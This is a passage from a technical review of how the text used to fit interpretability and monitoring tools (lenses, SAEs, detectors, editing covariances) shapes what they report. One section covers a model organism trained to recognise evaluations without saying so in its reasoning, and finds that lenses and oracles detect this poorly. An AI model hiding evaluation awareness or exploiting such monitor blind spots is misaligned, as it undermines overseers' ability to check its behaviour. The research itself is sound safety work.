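Johnston and colleagues dropped the missed directions for one of their detectors, so it cannot detect anomalies there. Min and colleagues kept only the 4,096 variances and left out the correlations, so their monitor would not distinguish (1, 1) from (1, −1) in the earlier example. For the much smaller matrix that combines the layers, they used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix in a proportion calculated from the data. This reduces sampling noise, but it uses only the reference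 samples, so it cannot correct for a difference between them and chat.

Even variances alone are noisy when estimated from 200 examples. In the idealized case of 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the squared distance of a new example averages about 2% more than that of the examples used for the estimate, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. This may partly explain why Min and colleagues' monitor blocked 12–16% of clean prompts instead of the intended 10%. When they set the threshold, they held out each example in turn when estimating the matrix that combines the layers, but apparently not when estimating the means and variances of the coordinates.

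### First tokens and chat templates

The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of text. In many models, a few coordinates take extreme values at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports values hundreds or thousands of times those at other tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the extreme values appear in the same coordinates whatever the input. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, while in LLaMA2-7B-Chat they also occur at the first full stop or newline.

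Extreme values distort a spread even more than a mean. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and averages 0 with a variance of 1 everywhere else. Over 100-token passages, its overall mean is 10 and its standard deviation is about 100. A value of 5 at a later token is five standard deviations from the mean for that position, but only about 0.05 standard deviations from the overall mean. Calculating the overall mean and standard deviation without the first token would restore the distance to five.

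Software settings can change where the extreme values occur. *House of Cards* (2024) found them at the first full stop in Mistral-7B when the text had no beginning-of-text marker, and at the marker when the text started with one. Two developers can therefore store different statistics for the same documents if only one uses software that adds the marker.

Chat templates have a similar effect. If a template adds 30 tokens to a 20-token message, 60% of the positions are template text, so an average over all positions mostly reflects the template. Reading only the last token of the prompt, as Min and colleagues do, avoids this mixture. But that token is often the same marker in every chat, so an average over the last words of web pages would be a poor reference for it. A developer can keep separate statistics for template markers, user text and replies, but no published experiment appears to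 have measured how much this changes a detector's alarms.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen property from them, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

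edited h = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W whitens the activation, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept's labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to:

edited h = h − cδ, where c = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) ÷ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the mean-difference vector between the classes. Every activation moves along δ, and the mean and covariance determine how far.

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can tell the classes apart on the distribution that supplied its means and covariances. Suppose that on the fitting corpus the two classes average (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the overall mean is zero, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. LEACE then sets the first coordinate to zero, and both averages become (0, 0). If the classes average (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on chat data, the same edit leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a linear classifier can tell the classes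 apart by the second coordinate.

The vector δ and the covariance Σ can become inaccurate independently, with different effects on the edit. If the covariance changes on chat data but the classes still differ only along δ, the edit still makes the class averages equal, though it may disturb the rest of the activation more than necessary. If the classes differ in a new direction, the edit leaves some of the concept in place, however accurate Σ is.

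Directional ablation removes an activation's projection onto a steering vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and a covariance equal to the identity matrix. A researcher who uses directional ablation without centring or whitening therefore implicitly assumes this reference distribution, which real activations don't match.

An experiment in *LEACE* shows the value of these statistics. Erasing part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method without the covariance and mean adjustments raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech. The fitting and test samples, of about 4.2 million tokens each, both came from a copy of the model's pretraining distribution, so the experiment did not test how much of the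 concept would return in conversation.

### The Wikipedia covariance in ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT correct facts in a model by changing its weights directly. ROME edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT can edit thousands at once. Both methods change the second weight matrix in an MLP, W, which they model as a memory. Its input is a key k that represents a subject, such as Malaysia, and its output Wk carries information about that subject. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as trying to give the edited key a new output while preserving the outputs of a collection of other keys. ROME enforces the new output exactly, while MEMIT trades it off against preserving the old ones.

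If r is the desired change in the output, ROME's update is:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = the average of kkᵀ over the reference keys

Researchers usually call C a covariance, although they compute it without subtracting the mean. Of all the updates that change the edited key's output by r, this one changes the outputs for the reference keys least on average. Any other key q also receives part of the edit:

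change in the output for q = r × (kᵀC⁻¹q) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose the edited key is (1, 1), and Wikipedia text uses the first coordinate heavily and the second hardly at all, so that C has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A key at (1, 0) receives about 1% of the edit, and a key at (0, 1) receives about 99%. The method protects the model's processing of Wikipedia text by concentrating the edit in the second coordinate. If the model relies on that coordinate for computer code, the edit damages its performance on code.

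*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, estimated C for the model GPT-J from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied it by 15,000 to set the strength of the protection. A later method, AlphaEdit, confines each update to directions in which the reference keys have no component. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit computes these directions once, from a fixed sample. Directions computed from a finite sample are approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites earlier work that measured how the resulting leakage builds up over successive edits.

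MEMIT's developers estimated C from about 44 million tokens, but far fewer seem to be enough. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, note that GPT-J's keys have 16,384 coordinates, so C needs roughly that many independent keys to be invertible. That minimum gave poor edits, but twice as many tokens gave nearly the same results as the full 44 million. Llama-2 7B needed about ten times the minimum to match the full sample's results reliably, and small batches of edits sometimes needed extra regularization because the keys were too highly correlated. Gupta and colleagues tested the edited facts, paraphrases of them and neighbouring facts, but not whether a small sample also protects abilities such as mathematics.

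### Changing the corpus

*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated C on different text and measured what the edits damaged. One experiment used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, a chat model whose pretraining data is public.

| Text used to estimate C | Coding problems solved | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, from the usual source | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Wikipedia, from a pretraining collection | 23.2% | 37.8% |
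| The model's pretraining mixture | 23.8% | 48.5% |

The maths results support the idea that a broader corpus protects more abilities, but the coding results don't, because a different copy of Wikipedia produced almost all of the improvement. The difference between the copies may be due to how the text was prepared or to chance.

Kwon and colleagues also had each model generate its own reference text. They started each of the 100,000 samples with a random token, because the usual beginning-of-text marker tended to produce chat-style openings such as "Certainly!". After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of the maths problems with this reference and 10.9% with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia sample had about 55 million tokens and the generated one about 25 million, so a shortage of Wikipedia text can't explain the difference. The samples differed in length as well as content, since generated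 samples had at most 256 tokens and Wikipedia articles averaged about 550. The maths test also required answers in a strict format, so some of the loss may be in formatting rather than reasoning.

This is strong evidence that the corpus used to compute C affects which abilities survive editing. Neither reference consisted of user traffic, which Kwon and colleagues note is rarely available to researchers, so the effect wasn't tested on real conversations.

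Protecting other knowledge can also make the edited fact less reliable. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied models that recalled several new facts about a subject when completing a statement but not when following an instruction. The subject's keys in the two formats were similar, with cosines of about 0.9, but multiplying by C⁻¹ magnified their small differences. The edit's outputs for the two formats differed by 26.1 on average, more than the 23.3 that the edited fact could typically tolerate. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the difference to 17.4.

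Liu and colleagues conclude that C is unnecessary because keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular even without it, with a cosine of about 0.04 in their example. This argument is reasonable for a few edits to unrelated subjects. It is weaker for thousands of edits, because small overlaps can add up. It also doesn't cover the keys a model uses for maths or code, where Kwon and colleagues found the greatest damage.

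An edit should sometimes carry over to another key, such as the key for the same question in another language. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an English edit reaches the translated key with the ratio (kᵀC⁻¹q) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k), where k is the English key and q is the translated one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. The matrices estimated from Hindi and Urdu keys also differed more from the English one, but because the keys differ too, the comparison doesn't show how much a multilingual C would help. A higher ratio would not be enough in any case, because the translated question needs an output change in a largely different direction from the one the English edit makes.

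## Lenses and activation-to-text tools fitted to a corpus

When researchers edit facts in a model, a matrix estimated from Wikipedia affects which abilities the edit damages. A similar matrix in a lens affects the ranked lists of words that the lens produces, which researchers use to study steps of reasoning that the model never writes down. If a list partly reflects the text used to fit the lens, researchers can draw a wrong conclusion about the model.

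### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest of these tools, the logit lens, needs no fitting corpus. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described it in 2020. It applies the model's own last steps to a middle-layer activation h, skipping the layers in between:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes the middle layers encode words in the same coordinates as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the model, because each layer only adds to a running total, but less true in earlier layers. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" for layers in the first 58% of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

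Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It adjusts the activation before reading it:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and bias vector b. The developer trains them on text to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The tuned lens is good at predicting the model's next word but poor at showing the intermediate steps that lead to it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a planet as Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model's layers onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its lists.

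The bias b is also a reference statistic. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, it accounted for nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens, while the matrix A changed almost nothing. Because the bias adds the same vector to every activation, the tuned lens in those layers probably adds words that are common in its fitting corpus, whatever the model is processing. If the corpus consists of web pages, the lens would add words common on web pages even when the input is a chat.

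### How the Jacobian lens works

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It uses a Jacobian matrix to measure how a small change to a middle-layer activation h affects the model's final activations at the same token and at later ones. For example, if raising the first coordinate of h by 0.01 changes a final activation by (0.02, −0.01), the first column of the Jacobian is (2, −1).

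The Jacobian differs from one passage to the next, so the lens stores an average for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) ÷ ∂h(middle layer, position t)

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a pretraining-like distribution. To read an activation, the software multiplies it by J and applies the model's last steps:

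Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

An example from Gurnee and colleagues shows why the lens needs a Jacobian averaged over many passages. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Strengthening the spider signal in this prompt should raise the score of "8", so a Jacobian from this prompt alone might translate the signal partly as "8". Averaging over many passages leaves the signal's tendency to make the model say "spider".

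Interventions provide evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses. Swapping the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping also worked in an exchange closer to chat, in which the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping in a different item moved that item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. A lens fitted on pretraining-like text can therefore find directions the model uses when following instructions.

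Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results held up when they held attention patterns fixed, counted only present or only future tokens, or replaced the mean across prompts with a median. With as few as 10 prompts, the lens did better than the logit and tuned lenses. They also restricted the corpus and left out some positions, such as the first few tokens or those followed by punctuation, and found no meaningful improvement.

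This suggests that the lens doesn't depend on a precise fitting procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the corpus is unimportant. The main score measures how often a known intermediate concept appears near the top of the list, across six kinds of prompt. Two lenses can have the same score and still rank different words first for a particular activation. Also, neither change to the positions resembles a switch from web pages to conversations.

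### Changing only the language of the corpus

He and colleagues tested the effect of the corpus directly. They fitted Jacobian lenses on English and Chinese text from C4, a web-crawl collection, using 100 texts per lens. They then applied the lenses to the same activations, taken from the last position of 80 prompts at four layers, so any difference in the readings had to come from the lenses.

For Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted a second lens in each language on 100 different texts. This shows how much the readings vary when only the sample changes.

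| Lenses compared on Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Each percentage is the share of prompts on which the two lenses ranked different tokens first. At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens differed on every prompt. Sampling noise is far too small to explain this, so the lenses are good estimates of different averages, and fitting each lens on more text in its own language would not make them converge.

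Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results. English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts with 100 fitting texts and on 54–79% with 300. English and German lenses disagreed on 27–87%, even though the two languages share a script and the researchers excluded words that are similar in both. On Qwen, He and colleagues fitted only one lens per language and corpus size, so they could not measure sampling noise directly as they did on Ministral.

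One prompt states in Chinese that Beijing is the capital of China and asks for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 ("London") first. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the most common script in the top tokens across layers was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent with 300 fitting texts. It didn't occur in control prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns with the same expected token in both languages.

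The top word depends on the fitting method as well as the corpus. He and colleagues also fitted a lens by ridge regression, a method related to the tuned lens. When both were fitted to the same English corpus, this lens and the Jacobian lens gave different top words on 49–92% of Qwen prompts, about as often as Jacobian lenses fitted to different languages did.

### Shared features beneath different words

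"London" and 伦敦 are different tokens with the same meaning, so counting them as a disagreement exaggerates the difference between the two readings. He et al. used a tool called Sparse Readout Prism to measure what the readings had in common. The model scores each token using that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The tool trains a sparse autoencoder on these rows to express each one as a combination of a few features. A token's score then splits into contributions from the features, plus a remainder.

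For the London prompt, the same feature contributed most to both top tokens. Such matches were common. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first on 51% of prompts but had the same dominant feature on 75%. When the top tokens differed, the dominant feature still matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral.

The corpus still affected more than the choice between two translations. He and colleagues compared the full set of feature contributions using cosine similarity. Two Ministral lenses fitted in the same language had a similarity of 0.98–0.99, while English and Chinese lenses had a similarity of about 0.70 on both models. For unrelated concepts from the same kind of task, the similarity was below 0.10. The English and Chinese lenses therefore shared much of their content but weighted it differently. They overlapped least at the earliest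 layer tested, where lenses fitted on 100 texts had the same dominant feature on only 26% of Qwen prompts.

The feature dictionary doesn't depend on either lens's fitting corpus, which makes the comparison fairer, but it has its own reference distribution. It is trained partly to preserve the score of the model's top token on activations from English text, and He and colleagues don't report how a Chinese or mixed sample would change the features.

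### Does a model "think in English"?

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). At middle layers, their lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. They suggested that the model in some sense "thinks in English" before translating its answer.

The results of He et al. suggest that the words in the list are weak evidence for this, because a lens fitted on Chinese text might have ranked only Chinese words highly for the same activation. A pretraining-like corpus probably contains much more English than Chinese, which would favour English labels.

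Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the answer changed to 长, the Chinese word for "long". This shows that the model used something along those directions, but not that it was English. If a Chinese lens assigned nearly the same direction to 大 ("big"), the same experiment would seem to show that the model works internally in Chinese. A representation of size shared by both languages would explain both results.

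The claim also has support from the logit lens, which isn't fitted to a corpus. Wendler and colleagues used it in 2024 and found English-like intermediate steps. The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't directly undermine that result, although the logit lens has its own weakness because it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates.

Replacing English with Chinese in the fitting corpus is a different test from replacing web pages with chats. English and Chinese text share few words, so the two lenses learn to connect activations to largely separate sets of tokens. English web pages and chats share most of their vocabulary, so the top words might change much less. But chats also contain template markers, questions addressed to the model and replies in the first person. The same activation could lead a model to apologise in a chat and to continue a paragraph on a web page. Switching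 from web pages to chats could therefore have a smaller effect overall but still change the words that matter most in a safety audit, such as "refuse" or "test". He et al. suggest a related experiment that varies how often the fitting corpus discusses oversight and checks whether readings about evaluation change.

### When the average fits no context

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why an average Jacobian may resemble none of the Jacobians that went into it. They consider a push of length one along a direction v in the activation. The strength of that direction in the lens is the length of Jv, which they break into a product:

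length of Jv = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the push's effect on the final activations. Lag coherence is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token and lower if it varies from token to token and partly cancels. Context coherence measures the same consistency across different passages. A document's topic should have high lag coherence because it stays relevant for many tokens, while a word's part of speech matters only briefly.

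An invented example shows how the fitting corpus affects a lens. Suppose the first coordinate of the final activation raises the score of the word "article" and the second raises the score of "sorry". A push along v changes the final activation at every later token by (4, 0) on web pages and by (0, 4) in chats.

| Fitting corpus | Average effect | Context coherence | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | (4, 0) | 1 | "article" |
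| Half web pages, half chats | (2, 2) | 0.71 | A tie |
| Chats only | (0, 4) | 1 | "sorry" |

The lens fitted on web pages has perfect coherence on its own corpus and gives the wrong word for every chat. The mixed corpus doesn't solve the problem, because its average effect occurs in neither kind of text. If the effects in the two kinds of text were (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the average would be zero and the lens would miss the direction. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to treat the same ideas differently.

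They tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. A key in the previous token showed whether the current token displayed a variable's true value or the opposite. The displayed value was never reversed for the first variable, was reversed an eighth of the time for the second, and was reversed half the time for the third. As predicted, the lens ranked the variables by how consistent they were. But the transformers' context coherence for the least consistent variable was well above zero, the value calculated for an ideal predictor. Trained models may therefore convert context-dependent information into a more uniform format, which would make averaging less harmful than the theory suggests.

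Ostrow and colleagues compared Jacobians from individual prompts with the average over all prompts in four open language models. The prompts included Wikipedia articles, Python code, mathematics and news. The average had a visibly different pattern of strong and weak directions from the individual matrices. This supports the theory's premise in real models, but it doesn't show how often the lens gives a misleading word.

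Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, put a limit on how well any lens of this kind can fit individual contexts. For each activation, they calculated the direction in which a small change would most increase a given word's score in that context. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the average angle between this direction and the lens's direction for the word was 77 degrees for the Jacobian lens and 75 degrees for the logit lens.

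A better corpus could close only a little of that gap, because a lens has just one direction per word at each layer. The best choice is the average of the directions found in individual contexts. Its average cosine with those directions cannot exceed the square root of their coherence, which is the average cosine between the directions in two different contexts. In the invented example, half the contexts have one direction and half have a perpendicular one, so the coherence is 0.5 and the limit is 0.71. In the real models, the limit halfway through the layers was 0.30 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 (an angle of about 70 degrees) for OLMo3-7B.

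Gu and colleagues measured these limits on Wikipedia passages. The limit depends on the contexts, so a lens for a narrow set of similar chats might do better. Gu and colleagues propose a method that instead passes the activation through the model's remaining layers and allows one round of attention to the preceding text. Its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones from mid-depth in both models. The method also uses a reference statistic, because it replaces the rest of the attention with typical outputs estimated on 256 Wikipedia passages.

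The Jacobian lens can still be useful for its original purpose despite a low cosine. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to remove the effects of the particular context, while Gu and colleagues count those effects as part of the right answer. As their method takes in more context, its reading approaches the model's final prediction, which a researcher can obtain without a lens. Some distance from that prediction is desirable when looking for an unspoken step such as "spider", but it is a problem when trying to determine what an activation is about to make the model do in a specific chat.

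Other researchers keep the averaged matrix but change what goes into it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs produces most of the effect, and proposes dropping the rest as noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes another version, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which also changes how the matrix is estimated. Such filters may reduce noise, but they also change which parts of the corpus count towards the average.

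### Lenses on chats and reasoning traces

Fitting a lens takes enough computing time to encourage reuse. He et al. needed about 11 GPU-hours to fit one for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts, and they estimate about 110 GPU-hours for the usual 1,000 prompts. The public Hugging Face collection *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for specific models.

Some researchers read reasoning traces with lenses fitted on generic text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B with 616 generic sequences. It applied the same lens to later versions of the model as they worked through addition problems. Because the lens stayed fixed, differences in readings between versions can't come from refitting it. But further training can change how the later layers use an activation, and the old lens would not reflect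 that. The paper treats the readings as descriptions of what the activation disposes the model to say, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used lenses averaged over generic prompts to find directions for doubt and certainty. Their uncertainty score outperformed established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, and pushing activations along the directions made a model hesitate on simple questions. This is encouraging evidence that generic lenses carry over to reasoning traces. But the score also uses the entropy of the model's predictions, which requires no lens, so its accuracy overstates the lens's contribution.

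*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a fitting corpus closer to the text under study. It fitted a lens for Qwen3-8B on 24 generic chain-of-thought texts (written reasoning), each cut to 128 tokens. It then counted words such as "false" or "mistaken" among the lens's top ten tokens while the model answered. The word list had 35 Chinese terms and 15 English ones, because the lens produced both languages. Counting both is a sensible precaution given He and colleagues' finding. But the experiment used only this lens, so it can't show what difference fitting on reasoning made.

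The strongest evidence that the corpus may not matter comes from *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026), which calculates a score from lens-adjusted activations. Fitting the lens to a different corpus barely changed the score's rankings (rank correlations of 0.964–0.990). Replacing the lens with raw activations or a simple compression of them gave correlations of only 0.373–0.780. *JLD* (2026) also found that lenses for image models were very similar when fitted on separate samples of images.

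These results are compatible with He and colleagues', because a score that combines many coordinates can stay stable while the top word changes, just as the dominant feature often stayed the same when "London" became 伦敦. The correlations are also less reassuring if the corpora were similar. A fuller test for chat would fit one lens on web text and another on conversations, then compare their readings of the same chat activations. Fitting each lens a second time would measure the noise.

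### Tools that answer in sentences

A lens can show "prompt" and "injection" as separate tokens, but not how they are related. Other tools translate an activation into sentences. Activation Oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are copies of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. The user inserts an activation into the oracle's first layer and asks a question, such as whether the model believes it is in an evaluation. A natural-language autoencoder learns to describe an activation in text from which it can rebuild the activation.

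The training examples are an activation-to-text tool's fitting corpus, and they determine which kinds of activation it learns to connect with which kinds of answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such tools carry an additional risk of confabulation, meaning descriptions with no basis in the activation. An unfamiliar activation may also be harder to notice than with a lens, because a bad lens reading often looks like noise, while an activation-to-text tool can answer in fluent sentences even when its training didn't cover the case.

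In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using an oracle and other tools built on the original model. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of each tool's best readout just before the model began to reason.

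| Test prompts | Jacobian lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, a set of real user chats | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH, a capability benchmark | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, on evaluation awareness | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, on evaluation awareness | 0.516 | 0.517 |

The median was 0.717 for the lens and 0.632 for the oracle, and Donnelly and colleagues conclude that neither detects the model's awareness reliably. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts using the same test results. With a different word list, the lens's median fell to 0.531. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

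The oracle's special training appears to have helped only a little. When Donnelly and colleagues switched it off and again chose the best of the 18 readouts, the underlying model reached a median of 0.580. The oracle did best when the question listed the option "deployment" before "evaluation".

The experiment can't show whether unfamiliar text caused the failure, because the model had also changed since the researchers built the tools, and the symbol was an imperfect label. The symbol varied with cues that a prompt was a test question, but not with cues about the intent behind a request. The oracle's poor result on WildChat is still a warning for monitoring, since those prompts are the closest of the four sets to ordinary use.

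## The text used to train and label sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few active latents. Unlike an activation-to-text tool, it produces no words, so researchers have to name the latents afterwards. An SAE therefore has two reference distributions. The text used to train the SAE determines which latents exist, and the text used to label them, often from a different corpus, determines what people call them.

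### Why a rare concept may get no latent

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how a common type of SAE learns. For an activation h, an encoder computes a value for each latent, and most of the values are zero. A decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises the average of this loss over the tokens in the fitting corpus:

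loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ is the penalty for each active latent. Another common type of sparse autoencoder, TopK, allows a fixed number of active latents per token instead of penalizing each one.

Because the loss is averaged over tokens, a latent's value depends on how much it reduces the loss when it is active and how often that happens. Suppose that λ is 1 and that a concept adds a vector of squared length 9 to the activation. A latent for this concept reduces the loss by 9 − 1 = 8 whenever the concept occurs. If the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the average reduction is 0.00008 per token. A latent for some detail of punctuation might reduce the loss by only 0.5 each time, but if the detail occurs once in 100 tokens, the average reduction is 0.005, about 60 times as much. An SAE with room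 for only one more latent will therefore reach a lower loss by using it for punctuation. On a corpus where the concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens, its latent reduces the average loss by 0.008, which is more than the punctuation latent does.

The model represents a rare concept whether or not the SAE has a latent for it. Without one, the SAE leaves the concept in its error or spreads it across latents that mostly represent other concepts. A larger dictionary can help the SAE learn latents for rare concepts, as can including more examples of them in the training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, cite earlier work at Anthropic that supports both points. One team found that whether a concept had a latent depended closely on its frequency in the training data. Another added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data and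 got more latents on the subject.

### Two scores with their own references

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well the model works when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The standard score compares the damage with that from zero ablation:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with zeros − loss of intact model)

Replacing activations with zeros raises a model's prediction loss so much that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. In one comparison by Kissane and colleagues, two SAEs raised the loss by 0.502 and 0.390, so the first increase was 29% larger. Going by their figures, zeros raised the loss by about 10.2, which gives the SAEs scores of 95.1% and 96.2%. If the reference were a replacement that raised the loss by only 2, the same SAEs would score 75% and 80%.

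The other common score is explained variance, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the mean activation. The mean comes from the test data, so the score depends on how much the activations vary in that data. A squared error of 2 gives an explained variance of 80% on text whose activations have a variance of 10, but 60% on text where the variance is 5. An SAE can therefore score lower on a narrow set of chats than on mixed web pages even if its errors are no larger.

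### Identical SAEs, different corpora

Kissane and colleagues tested how the training corpus affects an SAE by training two on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one on the Pile, a large public corpus used for pretraining, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations between users and various chat models. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, 400 million tokens of training data and otherwise identical settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile passages in Qwen's chat template as if a user had sent them, so template markers can't explain the differences between the two SAEs.

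| Fitting corpus | Test text | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, but the difference was small enough that using the Pile SAE on chats might seem reasonable from these scores alone. The difference was much larger on a specific safety task, rebuilding the model's refusal direction from a few latents. The researchers computed this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For each SAE, they took the latents whose average activity differed most between the two sets of requests and used linear regression to find the best combination of their directions. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to beat a single latent from the chat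 SAE.

The latents each SAE learned may explain this. Two of the chat SAE's three most important latents for this task were active on the template markers at the end of harmful requests, and the third was active on the markers at the end of harmless requests. The Pile SAE's top three also included a latent for the end of harmless requests, but the other two were hard to connect with refusal. The first of these was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE also had a latent for harmful subjects in general, which was active on words such as "bomb", but it was not among the top three. The researchers suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few requests for help with them, so a latent for such requests would rarely be useful.

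This failure barely changes the overall scores because they average over all tokens. The refusal direction comes from the last token before the reply, and a conversation has few of those. If one token in 1,000 ended a harmful request, an SAE could lose all information about refusal at those tokens and its average score would hardly change.

Kissane and colleagues also trained both kinds of SAE on the base version of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more faithfully than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model version for this task. Even an SAE trained on only the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, did better than the Pile SAE.

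These are preliminary results from one small model and one type of SAE. The researchers trained a single SAE on each corpus, so they couldn't measure how much the gap would vary between training runs.

### SAEs that carry over from web text to chat

Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, and tested them on LMSYS chats. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when they switched from web text to chats, and by another 2–3 points when they also switched from the base model to its chat version. SAEs trained on chats with the chat models did about 9 points better than the transferred ones, despite a quarter as much training data. The Qwen models showed little loss, which the researchers attribute to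 the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

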